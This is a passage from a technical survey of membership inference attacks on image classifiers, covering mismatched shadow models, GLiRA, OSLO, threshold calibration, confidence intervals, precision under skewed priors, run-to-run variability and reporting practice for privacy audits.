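*MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR* (He, Li and colleagues, 2022) provides the best-known evidence that shadow models don't have to match the target. This large comparison of nine attacks and six defences concluded that shadow models need neither the target's architecture nor data from the same distribution.

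The test used an attack classifier that receives only the three highest probabilities in the model's output, so the target and shadow models can have different numbers of classes. The figures below are the attack's accuracy.

| Target's training data | Change to the shadow model | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | trained on photos of 80 kinds of scene | 96.0% | 95.8% |
| Place20 (20 kinds of scene) | ResNet-18 instead of ResNet-34 | 95.4% | 94.7% |
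| CIFAR-10 | different learning rate | 85.0% | 85.1% to 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | different batch size | 85.0% | 83.9% to 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | fewer epochs | 85.0% | 84.2% to 84.8% |

He and colleagues also collected about 550 web images for each CIFAR-100 class. Shadow models trained on these images worked as well as those trained on CIFAR-100 itself, with attack accuracies of 98.3% and 98.2% against a ResNet-18.

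These results are convincing for the models tested, but those models were extremely overfitted. Each was trained on only 10,000 images without augmentation. The undefended networks averaged 100% accuracy on training images but only 69% on test images for CIFAR-10 and 33% for CIFAR-100. Label checking alone, which needs no shadow model, reached 83.8% on CIFAR-100. The attack classifier mainly had to learn that members get extremely confident predictions, which it could learn from almost any overfitted network.

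When He et al. trained the target models with data augmentation, the best attack's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 82.8% to 66.9% with flips and crops, and to 59.9% with stronger augmentation. The mismatch tests did not include these harder-to-attack models, and they measured only accuracy.

Their conclusion therefore holds for average accuracy against heavily overfitted models. At low false-positive rates, it is roughly right for similar architectures and for the optimiser, but wrong for augmentation and the source of the data.

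### Distilling the target into the shadow models

An attacker who doesn't know the target's recipe can still train shadow models to copy its behaviour. In GLiRA, an attack by Galichin and colleagues, the shadow models learn from the target's outputs on images the target did not train on, much as in Xu and Tan's attack. The attacker then scores the images under test with offline LiRA, using these distilled models as OUT models.

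The attack worked best when the shadow models ignored the true labels and learned only from the target. One version matches the target's probabilities. The other matches its raw outputs before they become probabilities, by minimising the squared difference. If the target returns only probabilities, the attacker can estimate the raw output for class k as

z_k = ln p_k − (1/K) Σ_j ln p_j

where K is the number of classes. This assumes that the raw outputs add up to zero, which was nearly true for their CIFAR-10 networks, and the estimates worked about as well as the real values.

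The table shows the TPR at 0.1% FPR against a ResNet-34.

| | CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 shadows | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 shadows | CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 shadows | CIFAR-100, VGG-16 shadows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline LiRA | 2.3% | 3.2% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| GLiRA, matching probabilities | 5.3% | 4.0% | 14.5% | 10.5% |
| GLiRA, matching raw outputs | 6.1% | 4.7% | 17.6% | 14.7% |

GLiRA, which trains its shadow models by distillation, beat ordinary offline LiRA on both datasets even when only LiRA's shadow models matched the target's architecture. But GLiRA still lost 17% to 27% of its TPR when its shadow models had a different architecture from the target. It also became weaker when the target was trained on CIFAR-10 and the shadow models on ImageNet pictures.

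An older attack, Trajectory-MIA, uses distillation to reconstruct how the target's loss on an image changed during training. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* explains that the attacker distils both the target and a single shadow model, which requires a lot of data. Galichin and colleagues could run the attack only on CINIC-10, because the CIFAR datasets were too small to supply both a 20,000-image target set and enough images for distillation.

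Like Xu and Tan's attack, GLiRA needs a new set of shadow models for every target. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes the need to retrain models under conditions close to the target's as the main obstacle to using such attacks for routine audits.

### Attacks through surrogate models

Some services return only the predicted label, which rules out LiRA and GLiRA. The attacker can still train substitute networks, called surrogates, and use them to prepare the queries.

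In the transfer attack, an early method, the attacker uses the target to label images and trains a shadow model on those labels. The attacker then tests for membership on the shadow model, in the hope that it also treats the target's members differently from non-members. In Peng and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the transfer attack's best precision was 60.9%, while their own attack, OSLO, reached 96.2%.

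OSLO alters an image and checks whether the target still classifies it correctly. One group of surrogates determines how to alter the image, and a second group determines when to stop, usually once their confidence in the true class has fallen below a very low threshold. The second group is essential because it sets a separate limit on the change for each image. With the same maximum change for every image, OSLO flagged 20.1% of members but also 13% of non-members. With individual limits, it could flag 7.8% of members and 0.9% of non-members.

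OSLO's surrogates never had exactly the target's architecture. To attack a ResNet-18, it used six other architectures, including Inception, DenseNet-121 and VGG-13. It found 6.7% of members at 0.1% FPR on CIFAR-100, while the best earlier label-only attack found 0.3%. Against a DenseNet-121, OSLO's TPR at 1% FPR was 2 to 12 times that of earlier label-only attacks across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Different combinations of surrogates gave similar results.

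This shows that OSLO can work without the target's exact architecture. Peng and colleagues ran no matched version for comparison, so their results don't show how much the mismatch weakens the attack. One of the six designs was also a close variant of ResNet-18.

The optimiser again made little difference. When the surrogates were trained with Adam and the targets with SGD, OSLO found 9.2% to 10.0% of CIFAR-10 members at 1% FPR.

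Adversarial training was a much more serious mismatch. With the same stopping threshold, Peng and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained target using two kinds of surrogates:

| Surrogates | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 15.7% | 0.7% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary training | 95.6% | 52.7% | 71.5% |

An adversarially trained target resists small changes to any image, so alterations that fool ordinary surrogates often fail on it, even for non-members. The mismatched attack has the higher balanced accuracy, but it labels more than half of the non-members as members. Making the stopping threshold ten times stricter lowered its false positive rate only from 57.4% to 52.7%.

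### Reporting a matched and a mismatched run

An evaluator should start with shadow models that match the target in architecture, recipe and data. *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) gives good reasons for matching the architecture. Many organisations use standard networks that an attacker could easily guess, and privacy shouldn't depend on keeping the design secret. With a matched test, the evaluator also avoids mistaking a difference between architectures for an effect of the defence.

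The paper regards this worst case as a more robust upper bound on the risk, but the bound applies only to the attack the evaluator ran, because GLiRA with the wrong architecture found more members than offline LiRA did with the correct one.

At least one further run should use shadow models based on a plausible but wrong guess about how the target was trained. For example, the shadow models could use only flips and crops when the target also used CutMix, or train on CINIC-10's ImageNet pictures when the target trained on CIFAR-10. For SVHN, the shadow data could come from the easier "extra" images. These mismatches are better tests than changing only ResNet-18 to ResNet-34, which would be too easy.

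Both runs need the same number of shadow models and queries. The evaluator should report the TPR at a low FPR as well as the AUC, and explain how the threshold was set. The TPRs for LiRA, RMIA and GLiRA in this section come from ROC curves, which require the true membership labels. Without these labels, a real attacker would also have to use the mismatched shadow models to set the threshold.

The target model can still be vulnerable after a large drop in the second run, because an attacker can try several recipes and check each guess by comparing the target's confidences with the shadow models' on new images that none of them trained on. Each additional guess requires training only one more set of shadow models.

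## Setting the threshold and reporting success

An attack's scores only rank the images, so the tester still has to choose a threshold for calling some of them members.

### What 25,000 non-members can resolve

The half split has about 25,000 non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% allows about 25 false positives. An FPR of 0.001% allows fewer than one, so a TPR reported at that rate is the TPR with zero false positives.

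Even with no false positives in the test, the true FPR is probably higher than 0.001%. If the tester sets the threshold at the highest of the 25,000 non-member scores, a new non-member is equally likely to rank anywhere among them, so on average it scores above the threshold one time in 25,001. The average FPR is therefore about 0.004%, four times the nominal 0.001%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval shows how uncertain a measured rate is. For k false positives among N non-members, *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) gives the limits of the 95% interval as

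- lower limit: the 2.5% quantile of Beta(k, N − k + 1), or 0 if k is 0
- upper limit: the 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1, N − k)

where Beta is a standard probability distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1. The formula gives these intervals for common test sizes:

| Non-members | False positives | Measured FPR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.048% to 0.18% |
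| 25,000 | 25 | 0.1% | 0.065% to 0.15% |
| 25,000 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.015% |

These intervals are slightly too wide, because the method guarantees at least 95% coverage and usually exceeds it. The Jeffreys interval comes closer to 95% coverage but doesn't guarantee it.

The formula also holds only if the tester fixed the threshold without looking at the non-members being counted. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) therefore sets its thresholds on one group of runs and counts errors on another. It also widens each interval when it tests several thresholds, because the more intervals there are, the more likely it is that at least one misses the true value by chance.

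The same formula works for the TPR. A TPR of 10.3% on 25,000 members has an interval of roughly 9.9% to 10.7%. But this interval applies to only one trained target at one threshold. Across Jebreel and Sánchez's 256 baseline CIFAR-10 targets, the TPR at 0.1% FPR had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, about three times the formula's value. With no false positives, the TPR was 4.0% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, about nine times the formula's value. The threshold then depends on a single image, the highest-scoring non-member, which differs from target to target.

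This is why researchers pool results over many targets. Carlini and colleagues repeated each CIFAR attack ten times. In *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025), Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues also used ten repeats, each with new shadow data, and computed Clopper–Pearson intervals for the TPR.

Averaging the TPR over targets doesn't improve the FPR resolution, though. If each target's threshold allows no false positives, the average is still a TPR at zero false positives. To measure an FPR of 0.001%, the tester has to apply one common threshold to all the targets. Forty targets give a million non-member scores, ten of which may lie above that threshold. These scores come from the same 50,000 images, so they carry less information than a million independent ones.

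It takes much less data to show that an attack beats guessing. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) calculates how often a random ranking would find as many members as the attack before reaching the allowed number of false positives. With 25 false positives, a random ranking of equal numbers of members and non-members would find 38 or more members only about one time in 20. A TPR above 0.15% at 0.1% FPR is therefore reasonable evidence of some leakage. With no false positives, five members at the top of the ranking are enough, since a random ranking has a 1 in 32 chance of starting with five members.

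### Thresholds from the target or from shadow models

An auditor knows which images are members and can sort the target's scores and set the threshold so that 25 non-members score above it. An outside attacker doesn't have these membership labels. Chen and colleagues call the two situations audit mode and attack mode.

Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, describe what the attacker can do instead:

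1. Train a model in the same way as the target, on data from the same source.
2. Run the attack on this model, whose members the attacker knows.
3. Find the threshold that gives the highest TPR without exceeding the chosen FPR.
4. Use that threshold on the real target.

For each target model, Jebreel and Sánchez computed the threshold that each of the other 255 models would need and took the median. The table compares the two methods for online LiRA at a nominal FPR of 0.001%, with standard deviations across targets.

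| | TPR, target's threshold | TPR, shadow threshold | Achieved FPR, shadow threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, baseline | 3.96% | 3.99% | 0.002% ± 0.003 |
| CIFAR-10, regularised | 0.25% | 0.22% | 0.033% ± 0.466 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 0.07% | 0.08% | 0.017% ± 0.045 |
| CIFAR-100, baseline | 4.62% | 4.67% | 0.003% ± 0.003 |
| CIFAR-100, regularised | 0.35% | 0.30% | 0.002% ± 0.003 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 0.27% | 0.24% | 0.006% ± 0.018 |

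The two methods nearly agree on the baseline models. The achieved FPR is two or three times the nominal FPR because the resolution is limited, not because the models are mismatched. The median of many zero-error thresholds should produce no false positives on about half the targets and an average FPR of about 0.003%.

The regularised CIFAR-10 models look much worse, with an average FPR 33 times the nominal value. Jebreel and Sánchez conclude that thresholds transfer poorly between models that generalise well, but one target produced nearly all the excess. The standard deviation across the 256 targets is 14 times the mean, close to the maximum of 16 times for that many non-negative values. That one target's FPR must have been about 7.5%, while the other 255 averaged around 0.004%. For offline LiRA, the same calculation points to one target with an FPR of about 66%.

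The shadow threshold worked on almost every regularised CIFAR-10 target but failed badly on one. That is still a problem for an attacker, who has only one target and can't measure its FPR. The drift on pretrained CIFAR-10 models is smaller but more widespread, since no single target could account for most of it. Regularised CIFAR-100 models show no sign of drift.

The threshold is more reliable when LiRA uses a shared variance. With this variant, the achieved FPR was 0.002% on both the regularised and the pretrained CIFAR-10 models, the same as on the baseline.

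A looser threshold also transfers better. At a nominal FPR of 0.1% on CIFAR-10, the baseline models achieved an FPR of 0.101%, with a standard deviation of 0.022 points. Chance variation in a count of 25 false positives alone gives a standard deviation of about 0.020 points, so hardly any of the variation comes from the threshold. The regularised models averaged 0.189% with the standard attack and 0.103% with a shared variance. Jebreel and Sánchez report this comparison for CIFAR-10 but not for CIFAR-100.

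Chen and colleagues measured how much balanced accuracy drops without the labels, using only five shadow models. On CIFAR-100, LiRA fell from 74.2% in audit mode to 67.5% in attack mode, while quantile regression stayed at 80.5%. Quantile regression probably avoids the drop because it learns its thresholds from the target model's own outputs on known non-members.

Other attacks could use the same idea. The FPR depends only on non-members, so an attacker can set the threshold on the target model itself using images that can't have been in its training set, such as photos taken after the model's release. The attacker needs thousands of these images, and they must resemble the non-members under test.

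Matching the shadow models' outputs to the target's also helps an attacker who doesn't know the training settings. In Pradhan and colleagues' tests on fine-tuned image classifiers, this worked almost as well as knowing the real settings. Choosing the settings that gave the shadow models the best test accuracy made the attack much weaker.

### From error rates to the share of correct accusations

Precision, also called the positive predictive value (PPV), depends on the TPR, the FPR and the prior, which is the share of members among the images the attacker might test.

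Out of N images, prior × N are members, and the attack flags a share of them equal to the TPR. The other (1 − prior) × N are non-members, and it flags a share equal to the FPR. Dividing the correctly flagged images by all the flagged images cancels N:

PPV = prior × TPR / (prior × TPR + (1 − prior) × FPR)

In the baseline CIFAR-10 result, the attack has a TPR of 10.3% at a measured FPR of 0.098%. If 1% of 100,000 candidates are members, it flags 103 of the 1,000 members and 97 of the 99,000 non-members, so its PPV is about 51%. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the same attack has a PPV of 99%.

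A shortcut is to compare TPR/FPR with the number of non-members per member. If the two are equal, half the accusations are wrong. Here TPR/FPR is 105 and there are 99 non-members per member, so the PPV is just above 50%. For a PPV of 90%, TPR/FPR must be nine times the number of non-members per member.

The table gives the average PPV on CIFAR-10 for online LiRA with a shared variance and shadow thresholds set for an FPR of 0.1%.

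| | TPR | PPV, 50% prior | PPV, 10% prior | PPV, 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9.2% | 98.9% | 91.0% | 48.4% |
| Regularised | 3.5% | 97.0% | 79.2% | 26.6% |
| Pretrained | 0.8% | 89.2% | 48.2% | 7.9% |

An attacker facing a low prior can use a stricter threshold. On the baseline models, standard online LiRA had a PPV of 94.7% at a 1% prior when its threshold was set on shadow models to target a 0.001% false positive rate, though it found only 4% of members.

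*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) tries to control the share of false accusations (1 − PPV) directly. It uses surrogate models to estimate how non-members score, converts each image's score into a relative probability of being a non-member, adjusts these probabilities, and compares them with a chosen significance level. The attacker can choose an acceptable share of false accusations instead of an FPR, but the result still depends on how closely the surrogates resemble the target model.

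### Why a PPV of 100% can be an artefact

If the FPR in the formula is zero, the PPV is 100% for any prior and any TPR above zero. Jebreel and Sánchez got a PPV of 100% for every LiRA variant when they set the threshold on the target model at a nominal FPR of 0.001%. They attribute this to fitting the threshold to the target. The threshold they chose was above every non-member's score in the test, so there could be no false positives.

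A more realistic calculation uses an FPR of 0.004%, which such a threshold would have on fresh non-members. At a 1% prior, online LiRA's PPV on CIFAR-10 is then about 91% for the baseline models, 39% for the regularised ones and 14% for the pretrained ones.

Shadow thresholds reduce the problem but don't remove it, because many targets still have no false positives and so count as a PPV of 100% in the average. On pretrained CIFAR-10 models, LiRA with a shared variance had an average PPV of 59% at a 1% prior, with a standard deviation of 42 points. Putting the average TPR (0.084%) and FPR (0.002%) into the PPV formula gives about 30%.

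The two methods differ even more on the regularised CIFAR-10 models because of the one failed target. With standard online LiRA and a 10% prior, the average PPV across targets is 91%, but the PPV calculated from the average true and false positive rates is 43%. The failed target counts for only 1/256 of the average PPV, yet it produced most of the false accusations. A report should give both figures, or at least say which one it uses.

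### Should a benchmark assume that members are rare?

Jayaraman and colleagues argue that evaluations should account for the ratio of non-members to members. In their example, a model is trained on patients admitted to a hospital during an epidemic. The non-members could be the rest of the city, so an attacker who picks residents at random will test far more non-members than members. An attack with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1% has a membership advantage of 98 points, but with 100 non-members for every member, about half of the people it labels as members are non-members. Jebreel and Sánchez recommend membership priors of 10% or less for the same reason.

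This is convincing for an outside attacker, but the right prior depends on what the attacker already knows. Someone who knows that a neighbour was in that hospital during the epidemic starts with a much higher prior than someone testing the whole city. Carlini and colleagues prefer the TPR and FPR partly because they don't depend on the share of members, which is often unknown.

An auditor who wants to know how much a model leaks doesn't need a skewed prior. The baseline model leaks the same information whether the PPV is 51% or 99%, because only the prior differs. An attack with a PPV of 51% can also be harmful, since it raises the probability of membership from 1% to 51%. Jebreel and Sánchez acknowledge that a moderate PPV can still give an attacker targets for further investigation.

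They also attribute the fall in PPV mainly to skewed priors combined with a badly calibrated FPR. Their CIFAR-100 results don't support this for regularised models. At a 1% prior, the average PPV for online LiRA fell from 95% on the baseline to 70% on the regularised model, although the achieved FPR was no higher. The PPV fell because the TPR dropped from 4.7% to 0.3%, which means the regularised model leaked less.

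A balanced test works even when the prior is skewed, because the formula can convert its TPR and FPR to any prior. This helps when data is limited, as for CIFAR-100, where Jayaraman and colleagues reported "insufficient data" at ten non-members per member. A balanced test also leaves more members for measuring the TPR.

### What to report

The right measure depends on which mistake is worse. A copyright owner looking for every image used without permission may care more about missed members than false alarms. For such cases, Chen and colleagues report the share of non-members the attack correctly identifies while missing only 0.1% of members. In audit mode, their modified-entropy attack identified 61% of non-members on CIFAR-100 and 17% on CIFAR-10. LiRA with five shadow models identified 2% or less on both.

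Any rate computed over a whole dataset can hide a severe leak. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, show this with a mechanism that reveals only whether one particular image was in the training set. In a test on 50,000 images, an attack's TPR could exceed its FPR by at most 0.002 percentage points, even though that image has no privacy. They recommend measuring the TPR at a low FPR on the most vulnerable images, or on images inserted to imitate them.

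A report on a CIFAR or SVHN test should therefore contain:

- **The data split:** the numbers of members and non-members, where they came from, and how the tester handled duplicates.
- **The target:** its architecture and full training recipe, including the learning-rate schedule and how the tester chose the checkpoint.
- **Its fit:** training and test accuracy, and the mean loss on members and non-members. Jebreel and Sánchez also recommend showing the loss curves.
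- **The attack:** the LiRA variant or other method, the number of shadow models and queries, and any differences between the shadow models' training and the target's.
- **The full ROC curve on logarithmic axes:** for one target with 25,000 non-members, the curve should stop at 0.004%.
- **The TPR at 0.1% FPR:** with the number of false positives, a confidence interval, the number of targets and the spread between them. If the report also gives a TPR at 0.001%, it should say whether this means zero false positives.
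- **The threshold:** whether it came from the target or from shadow models and, for shadow models, the achieved FPR on every target, so that one failed target is visible.
- **The PPV, if the report makes claims about real attackers:** at several stated priors, such as 50%, 10% and 1%, and never from an FPR of zero.

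## Repeating the experiment with new random seeds

A new random seed changes a network's initial weights, the order of its training images and, under the half split, which images it trains on. Repeating the whole experiment with a new seed usually gives a similar overall success rate, but the ranking of images by vulnerability shifts somewhat, and the list of images the attack flags changes a lot.

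### The overall success rate

On Jebreel and Sánchez's regularised CIFAR-10 models, online LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR averaged 2.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points across 256 target models. At 0.001% FPR it averaged 0.25%, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points, so the TPR measured on a single target model could easily be twice the average or almost zero.

In *On the Vulnerability of Data Points Under Multiple Membership Inference Attacks*, Conti, Li and Picek (2025) ran 77 attacks on several datasets, including CIFAR-10. Doubling the number of targets from 20 to 40 barely changed the average accuracy, but accuracy is a steadier measure than the TPR at a low FPR.

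### The flagged images

The usual measure of agreement between two lists is the Jaccard similarity, the number of images on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Suppose three runs flag these images:

- Run 1: A, B, C
- Run 2: A, B, D
- Run 3: A, C, D

Any two runs share two of the four images, so their Jaccard similarity is 50%. All three runs share only image A, so the three-run similarity is 25%.

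Jebreel and Sánchez repeated their regularised ResNet-18 experiment on CIFAR-10 twelve times, changing only the seed. In each run, they trained 256 new models and used each one as the target in turn. They counted an image as flagged in a run if the attack detected it on at least one of the 128 models trained on it. At 0.001% FPR, a run therefore flags about 1,550 images, while an attack on a single target detects about 60.

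| | 0.001% FPR | 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Images flagged per run (calculated average) | about 1,550 | about 6,350 |
| Flagged in both of two runs (average) | 954 | 4,239 |
| Jaccard similarity, two runs (average) | 49.8% | 52.1% |
| Flagged in all twelve runs | 367 | 2,748 |
| Flagged in at least one of the twelve | 4,833 | 18,132 |
| Jaccard similarity, twelve runs | 7.6% | 15.2% |

Jebreel and Sánchez describe this as severe inconsistency, but the twelve-run figures exaggerate it. Adding a run can shrink the set of images that every run flags or enlarge the set that at least one run flags, but never the reverse. The similarity can therefore only fall or stay the same as runs are added.

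A fair comparison needs a baseline with the same number of runs. By pure chance, two random lists of 1,550 images out of 50,000 would have a similarity of about 1.6%, and twelve would almost certainly have no image in common. A more demanding baseline keeps the two-run agreement but assumes that all images in some group are equally exposed. If each has a two-thirds chance of being flagged in each run, the similarity is 50% for two runs but only 0.8% for twelve. The measured 7.6% is about ten times that. At 0.1% FPR, the same calculation gives 1.1%, compared with the measured 15.2%.

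The attack finds a core set of images in almost every run and many borderline images in only some runs. At 0.001% FPR, the 367 core images make up about 24% of an average run's list. At 0.1% FPR, the 2,748 core images make up about 43%.

Agreement was lower still when the recipe or architecture changed too. Jebreel and Sánchez added runs with larger batches and more dropout, with mixup instead of CutMix, with a WRN-28-2, and with pretraining. Across 16 runs, the similarity was 2.5%, meaning that all the runs flagged only 2.5% of the images that at least one run flagged. They conclude that more than 97% of the images flagged in any single run were not consistently identified in the others, but the 2.5% doesn't show this, because one run's list is much smaller than the combined set. Some of the drop also comes from having more runs, and some from pretraining, which leaks less and so shortens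 the list of flagged images. The set shared by all runs can't be larger than the shortest list.

Requiring stricter evidence didn't make the runs agree much more. When each run's list included only images with no false detections on the 128 models not trained on them (OUT models), twelve runs shared 90 of 4,817 images, or 1.9%. Requiring two to five correct detections instead of one raised this to about 3.2%, and requiring 64 left no image in all twelve lists. The rule against false detections is harsh, because a single one among the 1,536 OUT models across the twelve runs removes an image from the shared set.

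### The ranking of images

For the ranking, Jebreel and Sánchez gave each image a score based on LiRA's log-likelihood ratios: the median over the IN models minus the median over the OUT models. Over all 50,000 images, the rank correlation between two runs averaged 0.83. The top of the ranking was less stable:

| Images kept | Shared by two runs | Jaccard, two runs | Shared by all twelve | Jaccard, twelve runs |
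|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% (50) | 26 | 36% | 6 | 3.8% |
| Top 1% (500) | 330 | 50% | 134 | 11.6% |
| Top 10% (5,000) | 4,157 | 72% | 2,633 | 33.5% |

Images that dropped out of the top 1% usually didn't fall far. About 70% of them were still in the top 3%, and 90% were in the top 6%.

Jebreel and Sánchez recommend using LiRA to rank images rather than to pick out a small set of vulnerable ones. As evidence, they compared the 0.001% threshold with taking the top 2.24% of each run's ranking, a cut-off chosen so that both methods gave the same number of images shared by all twelve runs. 2,280 images appeared in at least one run's top 2.24%, compared with 4,833 for the threshold.

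This comparison favours the ranking, because one unusual model hardly moves a median over 128 models but is enough to put an image on the flagged list. The ranking's advantage may therefore come mostly from combining many models well, which an attacker with one target model can't do. Someone who wants a stable flagged list can also require detections on several models, which made the lists agree better in the tests that allowed false detections.

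### Repeating an attack on the same target

In those twelve runs, the target models changed along with the shadow models. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) kept the target fixed and repeated only the attack, so any disagreement between the runs had to come from the attack. The study used 15,000 members, 15,000 non-members and 30,000 separate images for the attacker, and ran each of seven attacks six times.

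At an FPR of 10%, the average Jaccard similarity between two runs of the same attack was below 40%, except for the single loss threshold, which involves no randomness. Jebreel and Sánchez, however, cite the FPR as 0.1%. Runs agreed most on CIFAR-100, where the targets overfitted most. Most of the disagreement came from randomly dividing and ordering the attacker's data, while new initial weights changed the similarity by at most 5 points. Using more shadow models increased agreement only slightly.

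Conti and colleagues similarly separated the effects of retraining the target model, the shadow models and the attack classifier. When the target was heavily overfitted, retraining it changed the vulnerability of individual images less than retraining either of the other two did. Some of the apparent change in which images are vulnerable is therefore measurement noise, so even an audit of one released model needs more than one set of shadow models.

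Repeated runs do find mostly the same images when those images are highly exposed. Wang and colleagues added 300 deliberately mislabelled images to the CIFAR-10 members. For these, repeats of Watson and colleagues' attack, which compares the target's loss with a shadow model's, had a similarity above 90%. The images found by at least one of its six runs had a similarity of 97% with those found by LiRA.

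### Disagreement between attacks

On ordinary images, different attacks agreed much less. Wang and colleagues compared the sets of members that all six runs of each attack found at 0.1% FPR. Half the pairs of attacks had a similarity below 0.4%, and the highest was 8%. However, most of these sets had fewer than ten members, so the percentages depend on a few images. A better test of whether two attacks find different members would compare their disagreement with that between two runs of the same attack.

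Chance can also make an attack look consistently accurate on certain images. Conti and colleagues report that some attacks with an overall accuracy near 50% were right about particular images every time, over 8 to 12 targets. Random guessing has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right about an image ten times in a row. Among 20,000 images, it would be right every time on about 20, and Conti and colleagues list only the top ten.

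### Combining attacks and runs

Wang and colleagues use the disagreement to build stronger attacks. Their ensembles combine LiRA, Watson and colleagues' attack, a loss-trajectory attack and the reference attack from *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*:

1. Run each attack six times with different seeds.
2. For each attack, keep the images flagged by all six runs, by a majority of them, or by any of them.
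3. Call an image a member if at least one of the four attacks kept it.

The table gives the TPR at 0.1% FPR on a ResNet-56.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single attack, one run | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| Ensemble, any run | 2.5% | 7.7% |
| Ensemble, majority of runs | 5.6% | 20.8% |
| Ensemble, all six runs | 5.0% | 28.0% |

On CIFAR-10, six runs of each attack took about 3,500 minutes of GPU time. Three runs took about half as long and reached the same TPR of 5%.

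These gains are hard to interpret. Each LiRA run used 20 shadow models, so six runs used 120, and the obvious comparison is a single LiRA attack with all 120. Their LiRA was also weak, finding only 0.5% of CIFAR-10 members. They call it the online version, but they trained the shadow models only on the attacker's separate images, so it's unclear where they got the IN models for the images under test.

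A test with mismatched data raises a more serious doubt about the ensembles. The target model was trained on ImageNet pictures from CINIC-10, and the shadow models were trained on CIFAR-10 pictures. All four single attacks had an AUC between 49.9% and 50.6%, no better than guessing, yet the ensembles reached 78% to 80%. Combining four uninformative signals shouldn't normally produce this result. Until someone reproduces it and rules out that the true membership labels influenced the combination, the ensembles are better treated as promising than as a new standard.

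### Predicting vulnerability from one model

A single model gives only one right or wrong answer per image, so Dorseuil and colleagues define an image's vulnerability as how strongly it leaks across many random trainings. Their last-layer estimate, described earlier, tries to predict this from one trained model. A stricter test than the earlier one compares LiRA's most vulnerable 1% of images with the estimate's own top 1%:

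| | CIFAR-10, estimate | CIFAR-10, training loss | CIFAR-100, estimate | CIFAR-100, training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of LiRA's top 1% found | 25.6% | 17.3% | 13.5% | 7.4% |
| Rank correlation with LiRA, all images | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

On CIFAR-10, the estimate's correlation of 0.81 is almost as high as the 0.83 between two complete LiRA runs in Jebreel and Sánchez's experiment. But the second LiRA run recovered 66% of the images in the first run's top 1%, while the estimate recovered only about 26%. Although the comparison is rough because the networks and vulnerability scores differ, it shows that a high correlation over all images doesn't mean a method can find the most exposed ones.

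The estimate works better on images the model hasn't trained on, so it could help a developer decide whether to add them to the training set. Among these images, the estimate's top 5% included 79% of LiRA's top 1% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, compared with 63% and 37% among members. This may be because training pushes the loss on most members close to zero, which hides how unusual they were.

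The same problem may explain why the estimate did worse than the training loss (18% against 22%) on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Some of the ImageNet-100 networks had reached 99% training accuracy. The usual CIFAR-10 baselines fit their members at least as closely, so a tester should check the estimate against LiRA before relying on it for them.

### How many repeats each claim needs

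The table gives rough minimums for CIFAR-10. The first three rows are calculated from the spread between targets in Jebreel and Sánchez's tests, and the others are judgements based on the results above.

| Claim | Targets | Shadow models and repeats |
|---|---|---|
| A baseline recipe's average TPR at 0.1% FPR, to within about 0.4 points | 10 | One set of 64 to 256 |
| One recipe leaks 0.5 points less than another | 20 per recipe | One set per recipe |
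| A regularised recipe's TPR at 0.001% FPR, with a standard error of a tenth of its value | 64 | One set of 256 |
| How much one released model leaks | That model | Two or three separate sets |
| Which 10% of images are most exposed | Every model in turn | One run of 256, and a second as a check |
| Which 1% are most exposed, or whether a particular image is | Every model in turn | Several runs of 256, with averaged scores |
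| One attack finds members that another misses | The same targets for both | At least two runs of each attack |

Under the half split, the extra targets in the first three rows need no extra training, though they are less independent than the calculation assumes. Repeating the whole experiment takes much more computation. Twelve runs of 256 models would take about two weeks on the graphics card Jebreel and Sánchez used.

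A report that makes claims about particular images should give, for each run and each image, the share of IN models on which the attack detected the image and the share of OUT models on which it falsely flagged the image as a member. Similarity averaged over pairs of runs is easier to compare between papers than similarity over all runs together, because adding runs doesn't automatically lower it.

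An image that drops off the list in the next run may still be vulnerable. Jebreel and Sánchez point out that variation between runs doesn't rule out a risk from the one model a developer releases. To assess that risk, the tester has to keep the released model fixed and repeat the attack on it with new shadow models.

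## Judging whether a result overstates or understates leakage

Some critics of published membership inference results say that the target models are so overfitted that almost any attack would succeed. Others make the opposite complaint, that the attacks are weak and that the images that leak most can't be seen in average results. Both complaints can apply to the same experiment, because a tester can attack an unusually leaky model and still miss most of what it leaks.

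### Overfitted targets

In 2020, Rezaei and Liu argued that ordinary networks behave much the same on members and non-members, so an attack can't be accurate and also raise few false alarms. Their evidence included the CIFAR-100 attack described earlier, which wrongly flagged about 64% of non-members as members. LiRA, which came later, does find some members with very few false alarms, so their conclusion applies to the attacks they ran but not to membership inference in general.

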